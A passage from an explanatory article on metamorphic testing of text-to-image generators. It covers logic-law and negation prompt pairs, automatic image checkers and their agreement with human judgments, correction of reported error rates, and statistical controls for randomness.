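The researchers took these changes from their tests of language models and intended them to preserve the sentence's structure and meaning. But adding irrelevant text can change the meaning of an image prompt, because anything in the prompt could be a request. A language model answering a question can ignore an aside about a beach holiday, but an image generator given the same aside in a description of a kitchen may reasonably draw a beach.

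To score the pictures, the study used CLIPScore, which measures how similar a neural network's representations of an image and a text are. Its robustness score is

(1 − |C_original − C_perturbed| / C_original) × 100%

where C is the CLIPScore before or after the change. The text next to the formula says that a higher score means greater sensitivity, but the formula gives the opposite, and the study's own ranking treats high scores as good.

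| Generator | CLIPScore before | CLIPScore after | Change in the average | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolors | 32.62 | 32.18 | −1.3% | 94.77 |
| FLUX-1.1-Pro | 32.05 | 32.00 | −0.2% | 94.73 |
| HunyuanDiT | 33.32 | 33.05 | −0.8% | 94.44 |
| DALL-E 3 | 32.97 | 33.16 | +0.6% | 94.42 |
| CogView-3-Plus | 32.77 | 32.86 | +0.3% | 94.34 |
| SD-3.5-large | 33.44 | 32.58 | −2.6% | 94.03 |
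| SD-3.5-large-turbo | 32.56 | 31.87 | −2.1% | 93.48 |
| Playground-v2.5 | 33.64 | 32.27 | −4.1% | 92.98 |

The robustness scores in the last column don't follow from the averages. FLUX-1.1-Pro's average fell by 0.2%, which would give a score of 99.8, not 94.73. The researchers presumably applied the formula to each prompt and then averaged the results. If so, FLUX's CLIPScore changed by about 5% on a typical prompt, but the rises and falls nearly cancelled out. Chance alone could produce that pattern, since each picture is a new random sample and the study didn't run the same prompt twice for comparison. The scoring may also contribute. *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (2026) found that harmless changes to a picture's layout or a caption's phrasing moved CLIPScore and similar measures by 6% to 9% on average.

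The ranking means very little. The scores span only 1.8 points, and because the formula takes the absolute value, a generator loses points even when its pictures get better. The change in the average is more informative, and by that measure Kolors drops from first place to fifth, while Playground-v2.5 remains last.

### Five laws of logic

Logic offers a more systematic source of rewordings, because its laws guarantee that two statements are equivalent. In *MetaLogic*, researchers at the University of New South Wales turned five of these laws into prompt pairs:

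| Law | One prompt | Its equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Commutative | There is a cat and a dog | There is a dog and a cat |
| Associative | There is both a cat and a dog, along with an apple | There is a cat, along with both a dog and an apple |
| Distributive | There is a cat with either a dog or an apple | There is a cat with a dog or a cat with an apple |
| Complement | There is a cat | It is not true that there is not a cat |
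| De Morgan | There isn't a cat or a dog | There isn't a cat and there isn't a dog |

The guarantee covers only the logical meaning of a prompt. In logic, stating something twice adds nothing, so "there is a cat and there is a cat" is equivalent to "there is a cat", but a person who hears the longer sentence may well imagine two cats.

The researchers used simple objects (a cat, a dog, an apple, a banana and a cow) because they wanted to find failures of logic, not failures to draw something exotic. Each law has four variants: one with "and", one with "or", one with horizontal positions and one with vertical positions. In a horizontal pair for the commutative law, the first prompt describes a cat on the right and a dog on the left, and the second names the same animals in the opposite order. The associative and distributive versions add a third object in the middle.

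A separate set of prompts tests numbers from one to ten, with pairs such as "two cats and a dog" and "a dog and two cats". The template that *MetaLogic* prints for these pairs wrongly matches a cat and two dogs with two cats and a dog, which is a different request. This may be a misprint, since the example in the text is correct.

To compare the two pictures, the tool runs both through Florence-2, a vision model that it uses as an object detector. The pictures match if they contain the same object labels and the same number of objects. When the prompts specify positions, the tool also calculates the centre of the box around each object, which for a box with corners (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) is

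((x₁ + x₂)/2, (y₁ + y₂)/2)

and checks whether the objects come in the same order along the relevant axis. Say the cat's centre is 700 pixels from the left edge in the first picture and the dog's is 200. In the second picture the cat is at 350 and the dog at 650. The cat is to the right of the dog in the first picture and to the left in the second, which is a violation.

The tool only compares the pictures with each other, so a generator passes if it puts the cat on the wrong side both times. Missing this error seems unnecessary, because the prompt states where the cat should be and the tool already has the cat's coordinates.

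### How often the pictures disagreed

The researchers tested Flux.dev, an open model, and DALL-E 3. DALL-E 3 normally expands a short prompt before drawing it, which could make equivalent prompts differ in meaning, so they began each prompt with an instruction to add no detail. The violation rate was 59% for Flux.dev and 71% for DALL-E 3.

| Law | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| Distributive | 86% |
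| Associative | 73% |
| De Morgan | 59% |
| Commutative | 54% |
| Complement | 52% |

*MetaLogic* attributes the pattern to logical complexity. The prompts for the distributive and associative laws are also longer and more awkward, and they involve more objects, so the results can't separate the effect of logical complexity from the effects of these other difficulties.

Flux.dev's violation rate was 21% on "and" prompts without positions, but it averaged 63% with vertical positions and reached 85% with horizontal ones. DALL-E 3 had particular trouble with vertical positions and often drew several of an object when the prompt asked for one. In about 8% of cases, mostly with the longest prompts, the generators wrote some or all of the prompt as text in the picture.

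Violations also rose with the number of objects. About 90% of pairs agreed when the prompt asked for one of each, but often fewer than 30% did when it asked for seven or more. Bananas did worst, perhaps because photographs usually show them in bunches. The violation rate overstates the error rate on single pictures, because a pair can fail if either picture is wrong. If a generator gets a count right with probability c and its wrong counts rarely coincide, about c² of the pairs will agree. So 30% agreement is compatible with a correct count in about 55% of the pictures.

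To check the detector, the researchers reviewed random samples of ten flagged pairs and judged about 90% of the violations to be genuine. It is unclear whether they sampled ten pairs in total or ten from each category. If the 90% holds throughout, the violation rates fall to about 53% for Flux.dev and 64% for DALL-E 3. The researchers checked only flagged pairs, so they did not measure how many violations the detector missed. They also did not compare two images generated from the same prompt, so some of the disagreement may not come from the rewording.

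Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. It reports 1,600 images from 800 prompt pairs across both generators, but 800 pairs would need 1,600 images per generator. The violation rate for "or" prompts is 65.3% in the results, 75% in the discussion and 62% in the conclusion, while the rate for "and" prompts stays at 45% or 46%. "Or" prompts do worse on any of these figures, but it is unclear by how much.

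### "A cat or a dog"

A more basic problem with "or" is that two correct pictures can show different things. For "a cat or a dog", a picture of either animal is correct. Suppose a perfect generator draws only a cat with probability q and only a dog otherwise. Two of its pictures will then show different animals with probability 2q(1 − q), which is one half when both animals are equally likely. *MetaLogic* describes this case, in which a perfect generator appears to fail half of the time.

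Their workaround is to give every "or" prompt only one correct answer. Instead of "a cat or a dog", the prompt asks for "a cat and a dog" or "a dog and a cat". With P for the cat and Q for the dog, this is

(P ∧ Q) ∨ (Q ∧ P) = P ∧ Q

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". All correct pictures now contain both animals, so the comparison is valid again.

But these prompts no longer offer a real choice, so they test how the generator handles a strange sentence more than how it handles "or". The associative version offers the same three objects in three different orders, as if they were alternatives. One option in the distributive version lists the objects twice, joined by "both" and "and", and a careful human illustrator might draw two of everything. The tool would count that as a duplication error. The researchers concede that the convoluted wording may have skewed the distributive results.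 The higher violation rate for "or" prompts is therefore weak evidence for the paper's explanation that generators struggle with disjunction.

The De Morgan prompts have the original problem in disguise. The researchers say that they avoided plain negation by using double negatives, which bring a prompt back to a single correct answer. This works for the complement law, since "not (not a cat)" is just a cat. The De Morgan templates deny that there is "no cat and no dog", and with ¬ for "not", that gives

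¬(¬P ∧ ¬Q) = P ∨ Q

In words, there is a cat or a dog, or both, so only a picture with neither is wrong. A perfect generator that drew a cat alone, a dog alone, and the two together equally often would fail two thirds of these tests. The position variants have the same flaw, because denying "no cat on the right and no dog on the left" requires only a cat on the right or a dog on the left.

The published results are not enough to tell how many of the De Morgan violations are false alarms. The manual check doesn't settle it, since a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog really do differ. Very few may be false alarms if the generators ignored the negatives and tried to draw both animals every time.

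That possibility undermines the complement test too. A generator that ignores the word "not" will draw a cat for "it is not true that there is not a cat" and pass, so we can't tell from a pass whether the generator understands the double negative. The complement and commutative laws had nearly the same violation rates, 52% and 54%, as one would expect if the double negative made no difference.

### "No cat"

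*MetaLogic* leaves out plain negation because any scene without a cat is a correct picture of "no cat". One run of the generator might produce a beach and the next a kitchen, so comparing their objects would be pointless.

A tester could get around this by comparing only whether each picture contains a cat. Two correct pictures, such as the beach and the kitchen, would then match because neither has one. But the pictures would also match if the generator ignored the negation and drew a cat in both, and such shared errors are very common with negation.

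Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, used a relation that demands a change. They paired each negated prompt with a positive one, such as a tiger absent from a jungle clearing and a tiger present in it. The tiger should be in one picture and not in the other. Three vision models estimated how strongly each picture showed the tiger, and the score for the pair was

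R⁺ − R⁻

where R⁺ is the estimate for the positive prompt and R⁻ the one for the negated prompt. A perfect generator scores 1, and one that ignores negation scores about 0. The vision models got the same positive description for both pictures, "lit lamp" even when the prompt said "unlit lamp", because such models have trouble with negation themselves.

All six generators scored close to 0. FLUX.2, Qwen-Image-2512 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored between 0.020 and 0.038, while GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image reached about 0.09. On identical prompts, GPT-Image-1.5 scored 3.5 times the average of the three open models. Almost no generator left the object out of the positive picture and added it to the negated one, which would be the reverse of what the prompts asked.

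The scores exaggerate the failure somewhat, because the vision models respond only weakly even when an object disappears. When people judged pictures from FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512, they found complete success in 6.2% of a representative sample, compared with 0.5% by the automatic measure. But they saw the unwanted thing in 87.3% of the pictures from negated prompts. The human judgments therefore support the conclusion, even though the exact scores aren't very reliable.

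The other approach is to check each picture against its own prompt. Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) point out in *NegT2IBench* that a generator can pass this check by accident. Cups rarely fly, so "a cup that is not flying" will probably come out right even if the generator ignores "not". A generator can also pass by leaving the object out, since a picture with no bench contains no wooden bench. They therefore chose negated attributes and relations that could plausibly have appeared, and first checked that every named object was in the picture, so a picture of "a non-wooden bench" must contain a bench that isn't wooden.

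Eleven generators were tested on 4,800 prompts with up to two positive and two negated statements each. Nine of them did worse on a single negated statement than on a single positive one. FLUX.2-dev, for example, fell from 76.3% to 42.6%. The two exceptions were versions of the much older Stable Diffusion 1.5. Negation reduced accuracy most for colour, from an average of 85.0% for prompts like "a red cup" to 31.3% for prompts like "a non-red cup". Accuracy for nearness hardly changed, from 45.8% to 43.2%. Of all the statements that failed, 41.5% failed because the picture showed what the prompt had ruled out.

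Matching the positive and negated prompts doesn't fully isolate the effect of the word "not". A negated prompt is easier to satisfy by chance, because a cup can be many colours other than red. Elfatairy and colleagues suggest adding a third prompt that leaves out the colour. If "a cup" produced a red cup less often than "a non-red cup" did, mentioning red would be making red cups more likely.

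## Checking the images automatically

A metamorphic relation specifies what to compare, but a model still has to identify what the images show. In the motorcycle test, an object detector had to find the man before the test could establish that he had disappeared. The relation therefore only moves the oracle problem from the generator to the checker, the model that interprets the images.

This is still a good trade, because people can label a few hundred pictures and count how often the checker agrees with them.

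### Two images, or one image and its prompt

The choice between comparing two images and comparing each image with its own prompt affects which of the checker's mistakes matter.

If a detector never recognises hair driers, comparing its output with the prompt will flag a missing hair drier in every picture that should have one, including the correct ones. Comparing its outputs for two images avoids these false alarms, because the hair drier is absent from both lists of detected objects. For the same reason, this comparison doesn't reveal objects that the generator consistently omits.

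A detector's random mistakes cause more false alarms when a test compares two pictures than when it checks one. Suppose the detector misses one dog in ten, roughly at random. If the tester checks a correct picture of a dog against its prompt, the chance of a false alarm is 10%. If the relation requires two correct pictures to match, a false alarm occurs when the detector finds the dog in only one of them, and the chance of that is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%.

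Checkers also differ in what they read and in how much they reveal about a single picture:

| Checker | What it reads | What it returns | Can it locate an error in one image? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception Score | A set of generated images | One number for the set | No |
| FID | A set of generated images and a set of photographs | One number for the set | No |
| CLIPScore | One image and its prompt | A similarity score | No |
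| R-precision | One image and 100 captions | Whether the right caption fits best | No |
| Object detector | One image | Object labels and positions | Yes, for objects |
| Scene graph model | One image | Objects and the relations between them | Yes, for both |
| Question answering | One image and questions about the prompt | An answer to each question | Yes |
| Vision-language judge | One image, its prompt and often a list of requirements | Scores or verdicts, sometimes with reasons | Yes, if it judges each requirement separately |

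### Scores for a whole set of images

The Inception Score and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) both rely on Inception-v3, an image classifier. The Inception Score is

exp(average over all images x of KL(p(y | x) ‖ p(y)))

where p(y | x) is how the classifier spreads its guesses over its labels for image x, p(y) is the average of these guesses over the whole set, and KL measures how far the first is from the second.

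FID uses the lists of numbers, called features, that the classifier computes for each image. The tester summarises the features of real photographs by their mean μᵣ and covariance Σᵣ, does the same for the generated images with μ₉ and Σ₉, and calculates

‖μᵣ − μ₉‖² + trace(Σᵣ + Σ₉ − 2(ΣᵣΣ₉)^½)

A lower FID means that the generated set looks more like the photographs.

Gu and colleagues used versions of both scores with a recalibrated classifier. For Stable Diffusion XL, FID rose from 24.27 on the original captions to 25.63 when they swapped in synonyms and 25.60 when they replaced whole objects. FID therefore couldn't distinguish a harmless change from one that changed the scene. Even images that matched the altered prompts perfectly might raise FID, since they would show things that the photographs don't.

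The Inception Score changed more, dropping from 45.83 to 38.65 when the prompts gained an object. But this drop doesn't necessarily mean the pictures got worse, because a classifier may be less sure which label to give a picture with more things in it.

Neither score helps find individual errors, because a man missing from one of 4,062 pictures hardly changes the set's average. *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (Lan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes whole-set evaluation in general as much coarser than judging outputs one at a time or in pairs.

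### Matching an image to a caption

CLIPScore compares images with texts using a network called CLIP. R-precision uses the same kind of comparison to check whether an image matches its own prompt better than it matches 99 randomly chosen captions. Random guessing would succeed 1% of the time.

R-precision is a lenient test. If the generator leaves the man out of "A man is watching a bird standing on a stone," the picture of a bird on a stone will still match that sentence better than 99 random captions about kitchens, trains and pizza, so it counts as a success.

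R-precision also looks lenient in ACTesting. On the original captions, the five generators scored between 91.7% and 94.1%, close to the 95.5% for real photographs. Yet the scene graph model failed to find between 18% and 24% of the requested objects in the same pictures. R-precision probably misses many omissions, the scene graph model misses many objects that are present, or both.

Replacing an object lowered R-precision by 9 to 19 percentage points. Part of this large drop may be due to CLIP being worse at matching strange sentences. Testing this would require photographs of equally strange scenes.

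### Detectors and scene graphs

*GenEval* (2023), a popular benchmark with 553 prompts, uses an object detector trained on photographs from MS-COCO to find and count the objects in an image. To check a colour, it blanks out the background around an object and uses CLIP to classify the object's colour. To check a position, it compares the coordinates of the detector's boxes around two objects.

*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of where this goes wrong. If an object has holes, the program can't blank out the background properly, which affects the colour it detects. In a correct image of a "suitcase under a table", the boxes around the two objects overlap so much that the program will probably reject the picture. *DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) adds that detectors often fail on artistic styles that were rare or absent in their training data, and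 that GenEval often gives high scores to distorted pictures. A detector can correctly recognise a five-legged dog as a dog, for instance, so the tester misses the extra leg.

Reading relations seems to be harder still. In ACTesting, the scene graph model failed to find 32% of the relations in Stable Diffusion XL's pictures of the original captions. After Gu and colleagues both replaced and added objects in the captions, this rate was 35%, while the rate for objects rose from 18% to 43%. The two rates should have risen together, because Gu and colleagues write that a relation counts as failed whenever one of its objects does. Perhaps they did not apply this rule to these figures, and the model misses about a third of relations whatever the picture shows. They also say that relation recognition still needs to improve.

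### Asking questions about the picture

*TIFA* (2023) checks a picture by asking questions about it, which can cover things that are not on a detector's fixed list of labels. A language model turns the prompt into questions with known answers, and a second model answers them from the picture. The score is the share of correct answers. For the motorcycle prompt, the questions might be whether there is a man, whether there is a motorcycle, and whether the man is next to it. If only the last answer is wrong, the picture scores two thirds and the tester knows that the relation failed.

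*TIFA* was released with about 25,000 questions for 4,000 prompts. Its main weakness is that the language model can fail to generate a question about part of a complicated prompt, which leaves that part unchecked.

With VQAScore, a newer method, the tester asks a visual question-answering model whether the image shows the whole prompt and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. This single question covers everything in the prompt, but the tester can't tell from a low score what is wrong.

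Kamath and colleagues combine the two methods in Soft-TIFA. They build their prompts from templates, so they can also produce exactly one question for every object, attribute, count and relation. They then average the probabilities of the right answers. If these are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.20, the ordinary average is 0.70, which describes how much of the prompt the picture matches. The geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is 0.57. It falls faster when one part fails, so it is better suited to judging whether the picture as a whole is correct.

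With the same underlying model, Soft-TIFA gave a correct picture a higher score than a faulty one 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for the original TIFA method. But the scores can't be used as success rates. People judged 31.0% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's pictures fully correct, while the model's average Soft-TIFA score was 44.6.

*UniGenBench++* uses a vision-language model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, as the judge. The model receives the image, the prompt and a list of requirements with descriptions. For each requirement, it returns a yes or no and a written reason. The reasons are helpful because a tester can check them against the image.

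### How well checkers agree with people

Marjit and colleagues compared many of these checkers on collections of pictures that people had already rated. They measured agreement with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the checker and the people rank the pictures in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

| Checker | Correlation on GenEval's pictures | Range over six collections |
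|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.07 | 0.06 to 0.30 |
| GenEval's detector | 0.48 | not available |
| VQAScore | 0.51 | 0.33 to 0.70 |
| Judge in *UniGenBench++* | 0.57 | 0.40 to 0.61 |
| Soft-TIFA | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.72 |
| DynEval-4B | 0.59 | 0.49 to 0.80 |

Marjit and colleagues trained their own model, DynEval-4B, to copy the questions and scores of a much larger vision-language model. Its questions also cover distortions and other quality flaws, which may help it where the human ratings reflect quality too.

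CLIPScore does very badly here, although *GenEval* found that it agreed with people on 87% of the pictures where all five annotators gave the same verdict. The detector agreed on 91% of those pictures, and its lead on counting was 22 points. Those figures are for yes-or-no verdicts on clear cases, while the correlations require the checker to rank all the pictures, including borderline ones from very different prompts.

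*UniGenBench++* reports the most useful measurements for metamorphic testing because they cover individual verdicts. Five people judged 1,200 cases, each pairing one requirement with one picture, without seeing the automatic verdicts. Gemini-2.5-Pro matched the majority verdict in 86% of cases, GPT-5.6 in 87%, and the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B in 76%. Individual people matched the majority of the other four 94.8% of the time.

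These percentages overstate how well the judges perform. The scores that *UniGenBench++* gives for each generator imply that people considered 992 of the 1,200 requirements satisfied. A program that always answered "satisfied" would therefore match them on 82.7%, which is better than Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, shows the differences more clearly: 0.78 for people, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.21 for Qwen.

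Gemini disagreed with the majority 168 times. In 95 cases it rejected something that people accepted, and in 73 cases it accepted something that they rejected. *UniGenBench++* concludes that the judge is "moderately conservative", which is true of the counts. But people had accepted almost five times as many requirements as they rejected, and the rates give a different picture:

- False alarms: 95 of 992 satisfied requirements, or 9.6%
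- Misses: 73 of 208 failed requirements, or 35.1%

Gemini missed about a third of the real errors, and GPT-5.6 was barely better, missing 68 of them (32.7%). For a tester looking for errors, these misses matter more than the 86%.

Just over half of the disagreements between Gemini and people involved combined conditions, or ambiguous positions, relations and actions. Another 21% came from borderline visual evidence, and the rest from writing in the picture or vague requirements. Gemini matched people least often on logical reasoning requirements (80%) and most often on style (90%). People also agreed with one another less often on the harder categories, so a better judge wouldn't remove all of the disagreement.

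Errors in single verdicts matter less for rankings than for metamorphic tests, which depend on the judge's verdicts about two particular pictures. Gemini and the human majority ranked the ten generators almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96 and the same top three, so Gemini is good enough as a judge for a leaderboard.

Other recent judges perform similarly. In *TRACE-Bench* (2026), which tests generators that combine several reference pictures, four judges from Google and OpenAI matched people's checklist answers 85.4% to 88.4% of the time, and combining the judges improved the match. *WorldGenBench* (2025) found correlations of 0.70 to 0.91 between GPT-4o's checklist scores and human scores, depending on the generator.

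A judge may also favour pictures from a generator that learned from a related model. In *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained generators using criticism from one Qwen model and scored them with another. To rule out this bias, they added a judge from a different model family and a detector-based score.

Judges also use a lot of memory and time. Elfatairy and colleagues checked their negation tests with a detector, and compared it with judges on 600 images labelled by people. Some judges agreed with people about as often as the detector did, but they needed 2.7 to 11.6 times as much memory and took 0.49 to 3.29 seconds per image. At those speeds, judging ACTesting's 142,170 images would take 19 to 130 hours.

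### Why an old checker looks worse on new generators

When GenEval was released, its checker agreed with people on 83% of pictures, close to the 88% agreement between pairs of people. Two years later, Kamath and colleagues collected 23,226 human judgments on pictures from eight generators and found that the benchmark's scores had drifted far from human judgments. GenEval scored Gemini 2.5 Flash Image at 75.4% correct, while people scored it at 93.1%. That 17.7-point error is much larger than the improvements of 2 or 3 points that papers often report on this benchmark.

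Kamath and colleagues attribute the growing gap to the detector and CLIP having been trained on older images, which makes them unreliable on the new ones. That is probably part of the explanation, but a gap like this would grow even if the checker were equally accurate on every generator's pictures. The last column below is calculated rather than measured, and assumes that the checker rejects 15% of correct pictures and accepts 15% of faulty ones for every generator.

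| Generator | Correct according to people | Correct according to GenEval | Calculated for a fixed checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5% | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 56.6% | 53.5% | 54.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 75.2% | 69.8% | 67.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 77.0% | 69.6% | 68.9% |
| Flux.1-dev | 73.1% | 62.9% | 66.2% |
| Bagel | 87.7% | 78.8% | 76.4% |
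| Qwen-Image | 92.4% | 81.4% | 79.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1% | 75.4% | 80.2% |

The fixed checker comes within 5 points of GenEval for all eight generators. It seems to get worse as generators improve because it has more correct pictures to reject and fewer faulty ones to accept. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, this alone would produce a 13-point gap.

Kamath and colleagues provide better evidence of real drift. They tested VQAScore with three vision-language models released between August 2024 and September 2025, measuring how often a correct picture scored higher than a faulty one. This measure doesn't depend on how many pictures are correct. Each model did well on generators older than itself and progressively worse on newer ones. Soft-TIFA declined less, perhaps because simple questions are easier to answer about unfamiliar pictures.

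Most of an old checker's alarms about a good generator can be false. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for steering a generator during image generation, had GPT-5.5 review the 227 pictures that GenEval's checker had rejected. GPT-5.5 considered 190 of them, or 83.7%, correct. GPT-5.5 can also be wrong, but the figure is plausible. If a generator gets 95% of its pictures right, the fixed checker above would raise false alarms on 14.3% of all pictures and real ones on 4.3%, so 77% of its alarms would be false.

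### False alarms add up with every object

Gu and colleagues report that the scene graph model in their checker is 90% accurate, but do not say on what kind of pictures. They also reviewed 100 randomly chosen images by hand and put false alarms at under 10%. They give a figure of 8% in connection with misses, but it is unclear whether this is the miss rate or a setting of the detector.

A hundred images is a small sample. If 8 of them had a certain kind of error, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 4% to 15%. The definition of a miss is also confusing. Gu and colleagues say most misses are partly distorted objects that the detector doesn't recognise, but elsewhere they count an unrecognised distorted object as a correctly reported error.

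Even an accuracy of 90% is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose the detector recognises each object with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that it overlooks at least one of n objects in a perfect picture is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

which is 19% for two objects, 27% for three, 34% for four and 41% for five. Adding one object to a two-object prompt therefore raises the reported error rate by 8 points, even if the generator draws everything perfectly.

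Comparing two perfect images has the same problem. ACTesting's augmentation test requires every object in the source image to reappear, so each object has a 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, chance of causing a false alarm because the detector finds it in the first image and misses it in the second. For the caption with the man, the bird and the stone, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.91³, or 25%. When the removal test deletes the stone, only the man and the bird have to reappear, and the chance falls to 17%. In the entity-changing test, the two unchanged objects have to match in both directions, so the chance is 1 − 0.82², or 33%.

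Different operators therefore have different false-alarm rates because of how they are defined. Gu and colleagues report object error rates of around 60% for removal and up to 69% for augmentation. The difference in false-alarm rates alone could produce a gap of about that size, so these figures don't show that added objects make the generator fail more often.

Real detectors don't make independent mistakes. They may miss several objects in the same dark picture, which would concentrate the mistakes in fewer pictures, and they may make more mistakes when a picture is crowded. The percentages are therefore rough, but the direction is clear.

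Genuine errors add up in the same way. The prompts in *GenEval 2* have three to ten requirements each. People judged that Qwen-Image met 85.3% of the requirements but satisfied only 35.8% of the prompts completely, even with expanded prompts. An error rate per object is easier to interpret than one per picture because it doesn't rise just because the prompt is longer.

### Correcting the reported rate

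If the tester knows how often the checker is wrong, it is possible to correct the reported error rate. Let e be the true error rate, a the false-alarm rate (the share of correct pictures that the checker rejects) and m the miss rate (the share of faulty pictures that it accepts). The checker then reports an error rate of

R = (1 − m)e + a(1 − e)

and solving for e gives

e = (R − a) / (1 − a − m)

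*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, written in terms of accuracy, for language models that grade answers. The correction goes back to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen and works just as well for images.

The tester estimates a and m by having people label a sample of pictures that the checker has also judged. The figures for Gemini in *UniGenBench++* provide an example, with a = 0.096 and m = 0.351. The denominator is 0.553, and the corrected rates are:

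| Reported error rate | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|
| 12% | 4% |
| 25% | 28% |
| 40% | 55% |

With this judge, the reported rate is too high when the true rate is below about 21% and too low when it is above. The errors therefore shrink the measured differences between generators, or between source and follow-up prompts.

The corrected figure is also less certain than the reported one, because a and m are estimates. Suppose 25% of the judge's 2,000 verdicts are rejections. Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives the corrected rate of 28% a margin of about 5 points either way if people labelled 1,200 examples, as in *UniGenBench++*, and about 13 points if they labelled only 120. Most of that uncertainty comes from the miss rate, because a good generator produces few faulty pictures to estimate it from. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot sample, then collecting more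 of whichever type, correct or faulty, contributes more to the uncertainty.

People have to label pictures that the checker accepted as well as those it rejected, because the rejected ones alone can't reveal the faulty pictures it missed. *MetaLogic* had reviewers check only the rejected pictures.

The source and follow-up prompts also need separate samples. Suppose the true error rate is 20% for both two-object source prompts and three-object follow-up prompts, and the checker misses 10% of errors in both. With false-alarm rates of 19% and 27%, it reports errors in 33.2% of the source images and 39.6% of the follow-up images. The mutation appears to raise the error rate by about 6 points, although the true rate is the same. Correcting both figures with a and m from the source images gives 20% and 29%, which widens the false difference to 9 points. Using each group's own false-alarm rate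 gives 20% for both.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can happen with real data. When two language models were compared on biology questions, the denominator 1 − a − m for one judge was 0.09 for the first model and 0.38 for the second. In such a case, sharing one correction between the models can reverse the result, so that the better model appears, with high confidence, to be the worse one. Fiedler recommends estimating the denominator separately for each group before trusting any correction, and treating all the estimates with caution if it is small.

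A study like ACTesting, which tests the original captions and three operators on five generators, would have 20 groups of pictures. At ten seconds a picture, one person could label 120 pictures from each group in less than seven hours.

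## Separating the effect of a mutation from chance

The man in the motorcycle test may have disappeared because of the random seed rather than because a dog was added to the prompt. Even a perfect checker can't determine the cause from the two pictures, because the generator may also leave him out of a second picture made from the original prompt.

### One prompt, run twice

Say a generator gets 20% of its pictures for a prompt wrong, independently each time. For two pictures from this prompt, the possibilities are:

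- both right: 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%
- exactly one wrong: 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%
- both wrong: 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

The two pictures disagree when exactly one is wrong, or when both are wrong in different ways, for example if one lacks the man and the other lacks the motorcycle. So between 32% and 36% of the pairs disagree, although the prompt never changed.

If a generator gets a fraction e of its pictures wrong, chance alone can produce a violation rate as high as 1 − (1 − e)². A generator that got 36% of its pictures wrong, no two in the same way, would reach the 59% violation rate that *MetaLogic* reports for Flux.dev even if rewording had no effect.

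### Adding a control group

To account for chance, the tester measures how often pictures disagree when the prompt stays the same, and subtracts that rate from the rate for mutated prompts. For each source prompt, the tester generates one pair of pictures from the unchanged prompt and another pair with one picture from the source prompt and one from the follow-up prompt. The two pictures in each pair use different seeds. The tester must apply the same checker and the same relation to both groups of pairs. For example, if the relation for an added dog requires the man and the motorcycle to reappear in the second picture, the tester must also check for them in the same-prompt pairs.

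If 46% of the mutated pairs disagree and 36% of the control pairs do, the mutation can explain at most the extra 10 points. Those 10 points could also be luck, so the tester needs enough pairs to tell. By convention, testers often accept a 5% chance of finding an effect that doesn't exist and a 20% chance of missing one that does. The number of pairs in each group is then about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

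where p₁ and p₂ are the two disagreement rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two accepted risks. For 36% and 46%, this gives 7.84 × 0.4788 / 0.01, or 375. A slightly more exact formula gives 379, so the tester needs about 380 pairs per group and 1,520 pictures altogether. Detecting a 5-point difference would take almost four times as many.

Finding this effect by comparing pairs takes many pictures, because errors in the source pictures add noise. In the example, 46% of pairs disagree when the error rate on the follow-up prompt is 32.5%, assuming again that two wrong pictures always differ. If the checker can judge each picture against its own prompt, the tester can directly compare the error rates of 20% on the source prompt and 32.5% on the follow-up. That takes about 190 pictures per group, or 380 in total.

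The mutated pairs also provide a partial control without generating more images. If adding a dog makes no difference to the man, he should appear only in the first picture about as often as he appears only in the second. If, in 100 pairs, he appears only in the first picture 20 times and only in the second 5 times, McNemar's test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven when both outcomes are equally likely, which is about 0.4%. The test works for anything that both prompts name.

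To estimate an operator's average effect over many prompts, it is better to add prompts than seeds. Ten pictures of the motorcycle scene have more in common than pictures of ten different scenes, so they carry less information about the operator. A claim about one particular prompt, however, needs many seeds for that prompt. If the man appears in 8 of 10 source pictures and 4 of 10 follow-up pictures, Fisher's exact test gives a 17% probability that a gap at least that large would arise by chance. With 16 of 20 and 8 of 20, the probability is 2%.

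A tester who tries 100 harmless mutations at the 5% significance level can expect up to five of them to look harmful. Rerunning each apparent failure with new seeds removes most of these false positives.

*A Hitchhiker's guide to statistical tests for assessing randomized algorithms* reviewed software engineering publications from 2009 and 2010 and found that empirical studies of randomized algorithms tended not to account properly for their randomness.

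### Statistical metamorphic testing

In 2007, Ralph Guderlei and Johannes Mayer adapted metamorphic testing to programs with random output and called the result statistical metamorphic testing. A companion paper, *Testing Randomized Software by Means of Statistical Hypothesis Tests* (Guderlei, Mayer and colleagues, 2007), points out that testing research had mostly dealt with deterministic software, although randomized programs matter in areas such as simulation.

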